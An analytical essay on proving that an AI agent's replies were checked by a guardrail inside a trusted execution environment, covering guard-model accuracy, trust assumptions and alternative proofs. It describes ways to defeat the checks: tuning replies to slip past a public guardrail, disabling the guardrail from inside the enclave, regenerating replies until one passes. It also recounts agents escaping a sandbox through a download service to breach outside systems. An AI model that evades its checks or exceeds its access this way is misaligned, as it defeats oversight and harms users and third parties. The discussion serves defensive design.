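Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, and a developer could now choose a much better filter. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 24 systems on 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. The best was Qwen3Guard, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its largest version caught 94.9% of the harmful requests without flagging any harmless ones. It also caught 95.8% of a separate set of harmful replies.

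These results are probably better than a developer would get in practice, because the researchers left out borderline cases. *ToxicChat*, the dataset used to test Llama Guard 3 above, contains real conversations with a chatbot, which are often harder to classify. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a rival guardrail, reports several open models' F1 scores on ToxicChat's user requests. The F1 score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100 and is high only when both are high.

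| Guardrail | Clearly harmful requests caught (Waibl and colleagues) | F1 on ToxicChat requests (*YuFeng-XGuard*) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 94.9% | 63.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.3% | 81.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 92.7% | 58.9 |
| WildGuard | 92.5% | 64.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 89.0% | 71.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 42.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Not tested | 48.4 |

Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. Its strict setting treats controversial texts as harmful, and its loose setting lets them through. The strict setting did better on the clearly harmful requests and much worse on the real conversations, so a user who sees "Qwen3Guard" in the public code also needs to know the setting. A newer version can also do worse than an older one, as Llama Guard 4 did against Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat.

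Accuracy can also drop in specialised subjects. OpenAI's moderation service caught 74.1% of the harmful requests in the test by Waibl and colleagues. It blocked only 46% in the test from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which includes medical requests that disguise their harmful purpose.

The largest drop comes when a guardrail built for chats has to judge an agent's actions. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on records of agents carrying out long tasks with tools. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 7.3, and a mid-sized Qwen3Guard scored 8.3. AgentDoG, which was designed for such records, scored 71.1. A proof that Llama Guard checked every tool call might therefore give little assurance that the agent's actions are safe, even though it gives some protection against harmful text. The test used records of whole tasks, so results for single tool calls could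 differ.

Pham and colleagues also showed that this weakness is partly due to how models are trained. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as requests, replies, conversations and records of agents' actions, then trained a small Qwen3Guard model to recognise the same danger in each form. Its score on the agent records rose from 9.8 to 66.4, about the same as GPT-5.2's, and its accuracy on ordinary chats hardly changed. They caution that the training data was synthetic and that the results don't extend to entirely new tools or kinds of harm.

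### When the hidden prompt is hostile

None of the texts behind these error rates were written to beat the particular guardrail in the developer's wrapper. A dishonest developer could do more damage, because the guardrail has to be public for the proof to mean much, and the developer can study its weaknesses and prepare an agent whose misleading replies pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs, but they did not test how often such an attempt would succeed.

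Keeping the guardrail secret would defeat the purpose of the proof. Publishing it also lets independent researchers find and report weaknesses. Their reports help users if developers switch to the corrected version and users stop accepting proofs for the old one.

ALICE might not need to defeat its guardrail, because most guardrails don't check for bias. The table gives the likely results for three replies that ALICE's sales prompt could produce, based on judgements about what each kind of guardrail checks, not on tests.

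| Guardrail | "Analysts project tenfold returns within a year" | A list of true, favourable facts with the bad news left out | "ALICE suits most investors, though all shares carry some risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for violence, hate and similar content | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Fact checker | May flag it if no such analysts exist | Probably passes | Probably passes, as an opinion |
| Filter for investment advice | Should flag it as a forecast | May pass, as information | Should flag it as advice |
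| Fixed notice that ALICE wrote the assistant's instructions | Passes with the notice | Passes with the notice | Passes with the notice |

The filter for investment advice looks the most promising, but adding the topic to a general guardrail's instructions may not make it a good filter. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) tested four open guardrails on questions and answers from exercises in which people tried to make financial AI systems misbehave. The risks included advice to buy or sell and price forecasts, as well as market abuse and leaks of confidential information. Llama Guard 3 caught 12% of the unsafe answers. When the researchers added the financial risks to its instructions, it caught 13%, and its false alarms on normal business questions rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. The same change raised the share caught by ShieldGemma, a guardrail from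 Google, from 2% to 25%, but it then flagged almost a third of the normal questions.

A filter trained on financial examples might do much better. But if it blocked every recommendation, ALICE would no longer have an investment assistant to sell. The filter would have to block only biased advice, which is difficult to identify from one reply because the same sentence, such as "ALICE suits most investors", might be an honest opinion from one assistant and a sales line from another.

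The fixed notice is easy to enforce because a few lines of public code can add it to every reply, but it may not protect people much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI agent. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when the agent tried to persuade them, compared with 22.4% when a search engine displayed those books prominently. Labelling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect. When the researchers told the agent to hide its intent, participants detected the promotion less than 10% of the time.

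The experiment shows that a hidden instruction can change what people choose without their noticing, although people may be more careful when investing their savings than when choosing a free book. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) describes some ways hidden instructions can influence choices, such as recommending affiliated products or placing a product in otherwise neutral text.

### Which model gave the verdict?

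In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, GPT-5.1 wrote the replies and Llama Guard 3 checked them, but both models ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent requests to outside services for both, reaching Llama Guard through OpenRouter, the model marketplace mentioned earlier.

The public code shows which service the wrapper calls and which model it requests. The wrapper can also check the service's certificate, so that the developer can't redirect the request to an impostor. But because the attestation covers only the enclave, it shows that the wrapper requested Llama Guard 3 from OpenRouter and acted on the response, and can't show which model produced that response.

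This brings back the problem of model substitution, because the proof would look the same if the service supplied a weaker model. There is no sign that this happened in the experiments. The risk is also smaller than with an ordinary hosted agent, because ALICE can't switch the model unless it controls the outside service or has that service's help. Jin and colleagues point out that users can look up the service in the public code and decide whether they trust it.

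Anyone can also test the service separately by downloading a genuine copy of Llama Guard for free and comparing its results with the service's. As with other black-box tests, a match would not show how the service handles later requests.

The developer could avoid the question by running the guard model inside the enclave. The wrapper would have to contain the model or check its hash before using it, so that the measurement covered it. Jin and colleagues give no cost for this, so the figures here are a rough estimate. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and normally needs two bytes for each. These would fill all 16 gigabytes of the prototype server's memory, so the developer would normally need the next size up, which costs twice as much, about $3,360 a year.

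Speed is a bigger difficulty. Nitro Enclaves can't use the graphics processors that normally run such models. Checking a 500-token text with an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 trillion operations (2 × 8 billion × 500), which would probably take tens of seconds on a few ordinary processor cores. Customers might accept that delay from a fact checker that already takes 20 seconds, but not from a simple content filter.

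A smaller guard model would help a lot. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters, needs a little over one gigabyte and would take less than a tenth of the time. Waibl and colleagues found that it caught 92.7% of clearly harmful requests, about two percentage points fewer than the 8-billion-parameter version. A hobbyist could perhaps run it on the prototype's existing server. For a simple content filter, it seems a better choice than a larger model that nobody can identify.

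A developer who needs the larger model could use a TEE that includes a graphics processor. Waibl and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on an Nvidia H100 processor, where it took 0.19 seconds per request and cost about 13 US cents per 1,000 requests. This implies a rental price of about $2.40 an hour, or $21,000 a year if the processor runs continuously. That is far too much for one small bot, but many bots could share the processor. Processing requests in batches cut the cost to less than half a cent per 1,000.

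Moving the guard model inside the enclave wouldn't prove which model wrote the reply. That matters less for this claim, because the guardrail checks the text whichever model wrote it. The move also wouldn't be enough for Loki, which checks claims by searching the web. Loki's verdict depends on the pages an outside search service returns, and a company like ALICE may have written many of the pages about itself.

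### Ways around the wrapper

The proof assumes that nothing can bypass the guardrail. Computer security researchers call this complete mediation, meaning that a trusted component must check every request before it takes effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that this component should be small and built for the purpose, and should treat the AI model as a possible attacker.

The prototype is far from that ideal because OpenClaw can run commands and shares an enclave with the guardrail. If a hostile agent used a command to stop or change the guardrail after the TEE had measured the program, the attestation would still contain the original measurement. Jin's article therefore limits its guarantee to cases where the agent can't run arbitrary commands inside the enclave. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) uses OpenClaw as its strongest example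 of agent software not hardened against attack, which is another reason not to assume this condition holds.

Some actions may bypass the guardrail without any tampering. The prototype's proxy can check the model's request to run a script, but it can't check what the script does unless the script calls the model again. A harmless-looking request could start a script that sends several emails, and the proof attached to the next reply would not cover them.

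An agent can also get around its restrictions through an outside service it is allowed to use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents were working on internal tests with some safeguards turned off. The test environment blocked direct internet connections but let the agents download software through a shared service. The agents used this service to reach the internet and to communicate between tests that should have been separate. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outsider was directing them. A wrapper that checks messages to the model but allows downloads could have a similar gap.

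The wrapper also has to fail closed, meaning that it withholds the reply, or at least doesn't attest it, when the guard service doesn't answer. Otherwise, a valid proof could accompany a reply that no guardrail checked. The danger is greater in a Nitro enclave because all its network traffic passes through the developer's server, where the developer can block encrypted messages but not alter them. Anyone reviewing the public code should therefore confirm that the wrapper does this whenever a check fails.

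Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part of the agent to prompts and other text that can't run as a program. This is a good remedy for tampering because the developer could no longer bring secret code into the enclave, but it is incomplete. The developer could still use a prompt to get the model to run commands if the public wrapper includes a tool for that. The wrapper would have to leave out such tools or run them where they can't affect the guardrail.

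The restriction would suit a question-answering bot whose main secret is its prompt. It would seriously hurt a developer whose product depends on private tools, because the developer would have to publish them or move them to a service outside the enclave. The restriction also wouldn't stop ALICE's sales prompt, which is only text.

### Proofs for chosen replies

A developer doesn't have to attach a proof to every reply. In the Telegram prototype, the agent can choose when to offer one, and its private prompt may influence that choice. ALICE could tell its assistant to offer proofs for cautious answers about pensions and to say that the service is temporarily unavailable when someone asks for proof of a share tip. Each proof customers saw would be valid, but they might wrongly assume the guardrail had also checked the replies without proofs.

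If customers can request proof after receiving a reply, the developer could also send the reply unchecked and run the same text through the enclave only when a customer asks. If the text passed, the customer would receive a valid proof that the guardrail accepted it. The proof would not show that the guardrail checked the text before the customer read it, or that it checked any tools the agent used to produce it. The attestation's timestamp might reveal the delay.

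The developer can also discard replies it doesn't like. Suppose a guardrail misses 46% of unsafe replies, and the agent writes five versions of an unsafe reply. If the guardrail's verdicts on the five were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.54⁵, or about 95%. Verdicts on similar texts are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real chance would be lower. The customer would see only the version that passed and couldn't tell how many others had failed.

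The wrapper could make such gaps visible by numbering the replies in each conversation and including the number *n* in the commitment:

*d* = Hash(*n*, *x*, *r*)

If replies were numbered, a customer who received 1, 2 and 7 would know that four were missing. This wouldn't prove dishonesty, since messages also get lost. *Proof of Execution* (2026) goes further by combining an agent's permissions, the effects of its actions and a sealed history with an attestation. Either approach needs a safeguard against restarts, because a Nitro enclave has no permanent storage and would begin counting again from 1. The wrapper could generate a random identifier each time it starts and include it with the number, so that customers could at least see when it had restarted.

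If a bot advertises a guardrail, a messaging platform could also hide any of its replies that lack a proof. This would stop the developer from showing proofs only when it suits them, but it wouldn't reveal discarded replies.

### Who decides which guardrails are good enough?

Few users will read a guardrail's code or compare its test results. Jin and colleagues suggest that users accept proofs only for guardrails and wrapper programs that the community regards as best practice, based on research, shared tests and deliberate attempts to break them. A platform could keep a list of approved measurements and reject proofs for anything else.

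A list of approved guardrails would prevent the simplest abuse, in which a developer proves that it ran a useless guardrail with an impressive name. It would also give researchers a small number of guardrails to examine closely, instead of thousands of slightly different ones. But somebody would have to maintain the list, and Jin and colleagues don't say who. The maintainers would need to remove a guardrail quickly when someone found a serious flaw, even if thousands of bots depended on it. Widespread use of a few guardrails would also make each one a more valuable target for dishonest developers.

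The test results above suggest that one general list wouldn't be enough. Qwen3Guard might be approved for blocking harmful requests in chats, but not for checking an agent's actions or investment advice. Each entry would have to name the task, version and settings, and preferably give the error rates. ALICE's customers could then learn that the approved fact checker misses about one false statement in five, which would be more useful than the words "Fact-checked responses".

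## Whom must the user still trust to accept a proof?

A user who accepts a proof-of-guardrail no longer has to trust ALICE's claim that the fact checker ran, but must still trust several other parties, most of whom the user has never dealt with. The table lists these parties for a bot built like the OpenClaw prototype.

| Party | What the user relies on it for | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
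| AWS | Isolating the enclave, measuring the program and signing the result | A valid signature on a false statement |
| Suppliers of the kernel and start-up files | Files that do nothing hidden | Something bypasses the guardrail inside a genuine enclave |
| Whoever publishes the expected measurement | The value that belongs to the public code | The user accepts a different program |
| People who review the public code | Finding its gaps and faults | A faulty wrapper program passes every check |
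| Outside model and search services | Running the model or search the wrapper asks for | A weaker model gives the verdict |
| The software that checks the proof | Doing every check and showing the true result | The user sees a tick beside a bad proof |

The user therefore now trusts mostly parties other than the developer, which helps if those parties have less reason to lie. ALICE can profit from a false badge every time a customer buys its stock, while AWS earns the same server rent whether or not the fact checker runs.

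### One company with three jobs

With Nitro Enclaves, AWS supplies the hardware, hosts the machine and signs the attestation. Trail of Bits concludes that users must trust AWS completely, because nothing else in the system would expose a false signature. With Intel's SGX, another kind of TEE, this trust can be split between two companies, because Intel controls the attestation keys and a different company can run the machine.

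*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, adds that Nitro does not rely on encrypted memory, so it does not protect against an AWS insider with physical access. The survey still describes Nitro as the cleanest design among the three largest clouds, because one signature identifies both the program and the company in charge of the machine.

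Jin and colleagues answer that AWS already hosts the agent. This answer holds for the developer, but the user didn't choose AWS, has no contract with it and may not know that it is involved.

Their answer is still partly right for such a user, because the proof doesn't add another company to trust. If the bot ran on an ordinary AWS server, a dishonest insider at AWS could already tamper with its replies. But the proof makes the user depend more heavily on AWS. A user without a proof has no special reason to believe that the fact checker ran and can be cautious, while a user with one may invest more because of it, so a fault at AWS could do more damage.

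*Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, similarly considers the evidence that some clouds issue about their own machines sufficient for someone who has a contract with the cloud, but not when the parties are strangers who distrust each other. If AWS signed a false statement about a Telegram bot, the bot's users would probably have no contract under which to claim compensation.

Users nevertheless have fairly good reason to trust what AWS attests about a company like ALICE. AWS would gain almost nothing by helping one small customer cheat, and discovery could ruin the reputation of a service it sells to many others. This argument doesn't work for Amazon's own agents, because Amazon would be vouching for itself, as ALICE does when it signs its own promise. Amazon could avoid the problem by running the guardrail in another company's cloud.

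The Ritual engineer also worries about national security letters, which are secret US government demands for records. Such a letter threatens the developer's secrets more than the user's evidence, because AWS can hand over records without signing anything false. But a foreign government might not want to rely on an American company to protect either.

Using a second cloud would reduce the dependence on AWS. The survey points out that if several operators run the same program, one honest operator is enough to reveal that another has changed the result. However, adding operators makes secrets harder to protect, because each operator that holds a secret is another place where it can leak.

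A guardrail that checks only finished replies doesn't need the secret prompt. A developer could therefore keep the agent on AWS, run a second copy of the guardrail in another company's TEE and give the user both attestations. A false proof would then require a failure at both companies. The second copy wouldn't have access to the agent's tool calls, and it would add to the cost.

### Who can touch the machine?

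People with physical access to TEE machines have produced false attestations that passed the standard checks. Intel (2025) and AMD (2025) both say their products are not designed to protect against such access. AMD plans no fix, and Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected.

The risk that a developer will use physical access to fake the evidence is small when the developer rents a server in a guarded data centre and can't get near it. The risk is serious when developers own their hardware, because they have both a motive to fake the evidence and access to the machine. An ordinary attestation from an Intel or AMD machine identifies the program but not the location, so a user can't tell whether the machine is in a data centre or on the developer's premises.

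Nitro largely avoids this problem because only AWS can issue its attestations. But other developers may prefer their own machines, to save on rent or to avoid depending on a large cloud company. Blockchain networks that let outsiders contribute machines have already had to respond to the problem. According to the Ritual engineer's survey, every network that published a response either already required more than a valid attestation for admission or added such a requirement.

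### Tying a proof to a data centre

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a remedy called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). An ordinary attestation has one root of trust, the chip maker, whose key stands at the start of the chain of signatures. DCEA adds the data centre's operator as a second root. The operator certifies a trusted platform module (TPM) in each server, a component that records which software the machine started with and signs that record. The check has four steps:

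1. The user's software sends a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old attestation.
2. The TEE returns an attestation containing the number and a hash of the TPM's public key.
3. The TPM signs its own record, which contains the same number.
4. The user's software checks the operator's certificate, the hash of the key, and whether the two records agree about the software.

The hash of the TPM's key, included in the second step and checked in the fourth, stops a dishonest host from combining an attestation from its own machine with a TPM record from an honest machine elsewhere. In the stronger version of the design, the TPM also refuses to use its key if the machine started with unapproved software. The researchers built this version on Google's cloud. They also proved that, under their assumptions, a host who controls all the software but can't touch the hardware can't fake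 the location.

One of those assumptions is that the data centre's operator won't tamper with its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the operator would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from an attack. That is also the reason for trusting AWS, so the user of DCEA still needs an honest cloud but can find out which cloud to trust. In the weaker version, where the operator also manages the software underneath the TEE, the user depends even more on the operator's honesty.

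AMD's current TEE doesn't record enough about running software to support the fourth step. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach add that evidence of a machine's location applies to only one moment and depends on the operator's inventory. A colluding operator could take a certified machine out of the building, and it could keep producing valid evidence until somebody updated the records or the certificate expired.

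A simpler check is already available for Google's cloud. Flashbots, a company that runs services in TEEs and employs several of DCEA's designers, reports that Google now publishes a registry of its confidential machines. Flashbots' verification software can now use the registry to check, with a single request, whether a machine belongs to Google. This doesn't work for other clouds. Intel has designed a more general scheme, in which any hosting company can sign a statement that it owns a particular machine, but the scheme doesn't check the software underneath the TEE.

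### A registry kept by witnesses

The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a registry for machines whose operators can't or won't sign such statements. People inspect each machine and confirm which provider controls it. Despite the shared name, the alliance doesn't yet use the TPM check described above. According to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, the alliance's independent members must all approve a machine before its hardware identity goes into a permanent public record.

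The advantage is that no single company decides, but the work is slow because witnesses have to verify each processor. In December, zkVerify (2025) reported on one round of inspections and said a sixth machine would follow in the coming weeks. A large cloud has far too many machines to inspect this way.

A witness also can't know where the machine will be a month later. The alliance plans to add TPM checks and continuous monitoring. When the Ritual engineer surveyed the field, neither was in use and the public could not yet search the registry. Phala, one of the companies behind the project, sells TEE services, so it has an interest in users accepting the inspections.

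These remedies don't help a hobbyist with a machine at home, because no data centre operator will vouch for the machine. Users can reasonably refuse attestations from such machines, even though this excludes some honest developers.

### Which expected value is right?

Even with honest hardware, a genuine measurement is only informative if the user knows which measurement the public code should produce. If ALICE supplies that expected value as well as the reply, ALICE could run a wrapper with no fact checker and give the wrapper's hash as the expected value, which would then match the measurement.

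The materials on proof-of-guardrail could easily confuse a user. In the paper's example conversation, PCR2, the measurement of the application, begins with 5760ec66, but the project page by Jin and colleagues lists a value beginning with 998908e2 for users of the demonstration to expect. Neither source explains the difference. The researchers may have changed the program in between, but a user who checked the paper's value against the page's would have to reject the proof.

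To find out which value is right, a user needs three things:

- the exact version of the source code behind each value
- build instructions that fix the version of every component, so that others can repeat the build
- a current list of the versions that are still approved

The project page links to a fixed version of the guardrail's code, but doesn't state that the expected value came from that version. Each value could be correct for a different version, and one of those versions might have a known fault.

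The second item requires a reproducible build. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, in a University of Cambridge technical report, define this as a build in which the same source code always produces an identical file. Many builds aren't reproducible. A build tool may, for example, insert the date or download the newest version of a component, so the same code can give different hashes on different days. If the build is reproducible, several independent people can compile the code and publish their hashes, and users who can't do this themselves can rely on people who don't work for the developer. Someone still has to read the source code, because a harmful program can also have a reproducible build.

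Nitro images are difficult to reproduce. In 2024, Trail of Bits compared the prebuilt start-up files on an AWS server with copies from AWS's public code repository and copies built from source. The program that starts the enclave had a different hash in each of the three sets, as did the driver that communicates with AWS's hypervisor. The differences may be harmless, but ruling out tampering would have required examining the files closely.

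By AWS's definition, PCR2 excludes both of these files and the kernel. Trail of Bits' analysis shows that PCR2 also excludes the boot command line, which contains the settings passed to the kernel when it starts. The developer assembles the image, so a user who checks only PCR2 must still trust the developer for all of these.

AWS also offers PCR8, which identifies the certificate used to sign the image. With it, a user could accept any image signed by a trusted publisher, without needing a new expected value after every update. But the user then relies on the publisher to sign only good versions and keep its signing key safe.

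### Public logs and Apple's example

A reproducible build connects a measurement to source code, but doesn't show whether other customers receive the same program. A transparency log can help. It is a public list that the publisher can add entries to but can't remove them from without being detected. If a user's software accepts only measurements in the log, a developer can't secretly give one customer a special version, because its measurement would have to appear in the log, where anyone could question it.

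Apple keeps a public log of the software that runs on Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device encrypts each request so that only servers attested to be running logged software can read it. The system is meant to keep requests private, even from Apple's staff, but the same method could show which guardrail a server runs.

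Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version, but only some of its security-critical source code. Researchers can check that an image matches the log and study how it works, but they can't rebuild the whole system from source. Apple also allows itself to publish an image up to 90 days after logging the version. A harmful version could therefore serve users for weeks before outsiders could examine it, although Apple couldn't later remove the log entry.

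Apple fills even more of the roles than AWS, because it also makes the device that checks the proof. But its users chose Apple when they bought the device, whereas the Telegram bot's users didn't choose AWS.

Apple uses hardware attestation but still relies on outsiders to check some things that a signature can't prove. An independent observer monitors the inspection of new servers. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's statement about its controls over the system that prepares these servers for use, covering May 2025 to April 2026, according to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026).

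A log for guardrails could record each wrapper's measurement and source version, along with the names of people who had reproduced the build. Anyone who saw two different PCR2 values could then look up both.

### Who does the checking?

A computer can check a proof-of-guardrail in about five milliseconds, but research on similar security checks suggests that few people would run the check. Jin and colleagues expect casual users to rely on the community's judgement of which guardrails are good.

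Messaging apps such as WhatsApp let two people compare a code to check that nobody is intercepting their messages. In *Is That You, Alice?*, Vaziripour and colleagues (2017) asked 36 pairs of people to use three such apps after warning them about possible threats. On average, only 14% found and completed the check. When the researchers also explained why the check mattered, 79% did. Most people could therefore do it, but users normally have no researcher there to explain it.

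People also make mistakes when they compare codes. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (2017), Tan and colleagues showed 661 people codes in various formats, including false codes that closely resembled the right one. The false codes fooled 6% of people with the best format and 72% with the worst. A PCR2 value has 96 characters, and checking only the first six is not enough. Only about 17 million six-character beginnings are possible (16⁶), so a developer could try many small variations of a different program until one had the same beginning.

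A simple badge avoids the long codes but can mislead people about what it means. The padlock in a web browser means that the connection is encrypted, but Google found in 2021 that only 11% of the people it studied correctly understood the symbol. Many sites that steal passwords have a padlock too. Google announced in 2023 that it would replace the symbol in Chrome. Users may likewise take a tick beside an AI agent's reply to mean that the advice is sound. A label such as "Fact checker ran; it can miss errors" would be more accurate. These studies concern messaging apps and browsers, so the percentages for AI agents may differ.

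The wording also matters for the browser extension that the Proof of Cloud Alliance is developing. The registry shows only where a machine is and who controls it, so the software on that machine could still leak a user's data. Yet iExec writes that the extension's blue checkmark will let people know their data is safe without having to be hardware engineers.

Users of Apple's system don't have to do anything themselves, because the device does not send a request if the check fails. A messaging app could likewise check every proof against a public log and hide replies whose proofs fail. It should do this on the user's phone, where researchers can examine the app, rather than on the platform's servers, where users would again have to take a company's word. Users would still have to trust the app's maker, but one review of the app would cover every bot on the platform.

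Even without such an app, a few careful users could protect the rest. If 1% of users check their proofs and a developer sends bad ones to 300 people, the chance that at least one person notices is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that the developer can't guess who will check. In the Telegram prototype, users have to request the full document, so the developer can see who might check. Attaching a proof to every reply would remove that clue. A user who found a bad proof might still have trouble convincing others, because the developer could deny having sent it.

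Other agents may be the most reliable checkers. If a bank's purchasing agent deals with an unknown seller's agent, the bank can program its own agent to reject any message without a valid proof. Ordinary code should check the proof, because a language model might accept a line of text such as "tee_verified: true" as proof. The code will check every proof the same way, but the bank still has to choose which measurements and signers to accept.

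## Would other kinds of proof do better?

Other kinds of proof each address one weakness of proof-of-guardrail. Proof-of-guardrail doesn't show how well the guardrail works, while Attestable Audits prove a model's test score. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the reliance on a hardware company by replacing the trusted chip with mathematics. Containment verification proves that an agent's control software enforces a rule whatever the model does, whereas proof-of-guardrail leaves people to find the gaps in the wrapper program themselves.

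### Proving that a model passed a test

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address a case in which a model company, an auditor and a user don't trust one another. The company wants to keep its model secret. The auditor wants to keep the test questions secret, so that nobody can train a model on them. The user wants to know that the model answering is the one the auditor tested. Their system uses TEEs in three steps:

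1. **Prepare.** The company encrypts its model so that only the TEE can read it. The TEE makes a compressed copy and signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions, so outsiders can accept the small one as a copy of the original. A company can skip this step if the full model fits in the TEE.
2. **Audit.** The company loads the model, and the auditor loads the test program and its questions, all encrypted. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the program and the questions to a single score. This statement goes into a public log.
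3. **Inference** (running the finished model). A TEE loads the model again, compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. The user sends an encrypted question and gets back a reply with a signed statement linking the question, the reply, the model and the score.

The user therefore learns how the system performed on a known test, which proof-of-guardrail does not reveal. The conversation also stays hidden from the company that runs the service, whereas in the OpenClaw prototype the developer can read every message.

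But the score applies only to the model as the auditor tested it. In the published design, the user's question goes straight to that model. If ALICE added its sales prompt, the score would be weak evidence about the answers its customers receive. ALICE could instead submit its whole agent for testing, including the prompt, but it would need a new audit after every edit. Jin and colleagues say the main advantage of their own system is that a developer can adopt a guardrail others have already tested without repeating a full audit. Their argument is reasonable for a bot that changes every week.

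An attested score is also less useful for a public guardrail such as Llama Guard 3, whose error rate anyone can measure. The method is most useful when the model or the test has to stay secret.

### What the audit prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations, and compared the enclave with three ordinary set-ups.

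| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 cores, no enclave, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Graphics processor (GPU), no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without one ($5.80 / $2.61), mostly because it needed a larger machine. The paper's summary gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the four cores without an enclave ($2.61 / $0.12). With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of a GPU ($5.80 / $0.12).

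Speed was a bigger obstacle. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 200-token reply takes almost two minutes, compared with about one second on the GPU. The compressed model also answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. With 500 questions, chance could move such a score by about four percentage points either way. The attestation shows that the score is genuine but doesn't reduce this margin of error.

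GPUs with built-in TEEs have since removed most of this cost. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a finished system on such hardware might cost as little as five times the ordinary price. Later measurements are much lower. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combined an Intel TEE with an Nvidia H100 GPU and found that measuring and attesting common operations added less than 11%. It aimed for low overhead relative to the same work in the same protected environment, so the 11% excludes the overhead of the protection itself. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites figures from Cai and colleagues in which protected mode cut an H100's output by 2.9% when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one.

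These studies ran different tasks and neither repeated the Attestable Audits experiment, but they suggest an overhead of perhaps 30%, not 400%. A single protected GPU can also hold the uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues still saw a limitation for models too large for one GPU, because the protection did not extend across several GPUs.

### Certificates for other properties

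A TEE can certify facts other than test scores. *Laminator* (2024) introduced attested property cards, which are signed versions of the information sheets that developers publish about their models. The TEE performs an operation, such as training a model or measuring its accuracy, and signs hashes of the inputs and outputs. *Laminator* ran on an older Intel TEE that was too small for large language models.

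Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the idea to large models and to operations such as fine-tuning, compression and whole chat sessions. Training data can exceed 800 gigabytes and usually stays on an ordinary disk, where a dishonest operator could change it between readings. Their system hashes each record when the TEE reads it and combines the hashes so that their order doesn't matter, because training programs read records in random order.

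A developer who trains a private guard model could use such a card to prove its error rate on a named dataset. The card would describe the model in general, so the user would still need evidence that this model checked a particular reply. Proof-of-guardrail could supply that evidence if the wrapper compared the model's hash with the one on the card.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out a calculation correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. No chip maker or cloud company has to vouch for it.

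The method works because a false equation almost always fails at a random point. Suppose a prover claims that (*x* + 3)(*x* + 4) = *x*² + 8*x* + 12. The verifier picks *x* = 10 and gets 182 on the left and 192 on the right, so the claim is false (the middle term should be 7*x*). Two different quadratic expressions agree for at most two values of *x*, so if the verifier picks at random from billions of values, a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

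A language model's work consists mostly of multiplication and addition, so a prover can turn a whole run into equations like this, but with vastly more terms. The prover commits to the secret numbers, such as the model's weights (its parameters), before it learns the random points, and it can't change them afterwards. It also mixes in random numbers that hide the secret ones without affecting the check.

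In principle, a developer could use this kind of proof to prove the same statement as proof-of-guardrail without a TEE. A filter that looks for one forbidden word does so little calculation that a proof should be quick to produce. But Llama Guard 3 is a language model with 8 billion parameters, and proving a run of such a model takes far longer than running it.

Some published figures for policy checks come from simulations. In *The Aegis Protocol*, Adapala and Alugubelly (2025) propose that agents prove each action obeys a rule, such as a rule that an agent may write only unclassified or internal data to a log. They give a typical proof time of 2.79 seconds, but they drew the times at random from a distribution they had adjusted to have that midpoint. The figure is therefore an assumption of the design rather than a measurement of real proofs.

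### What researchers have measured so far

Proofs have quickly become faster to produce. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in less than 25 seconds, about 185 times as fast as one earlier system. According to Song, FlashProve, a 2026 system, handled a model with 400 billion parameters, using about 72 times the GPU time that an ordinary service needs to read the prompt. But these systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while commercial services use rounded decimals. The two versions' results can diverge during a long answer, so an honest provider may be unable to prove the reply it sent.

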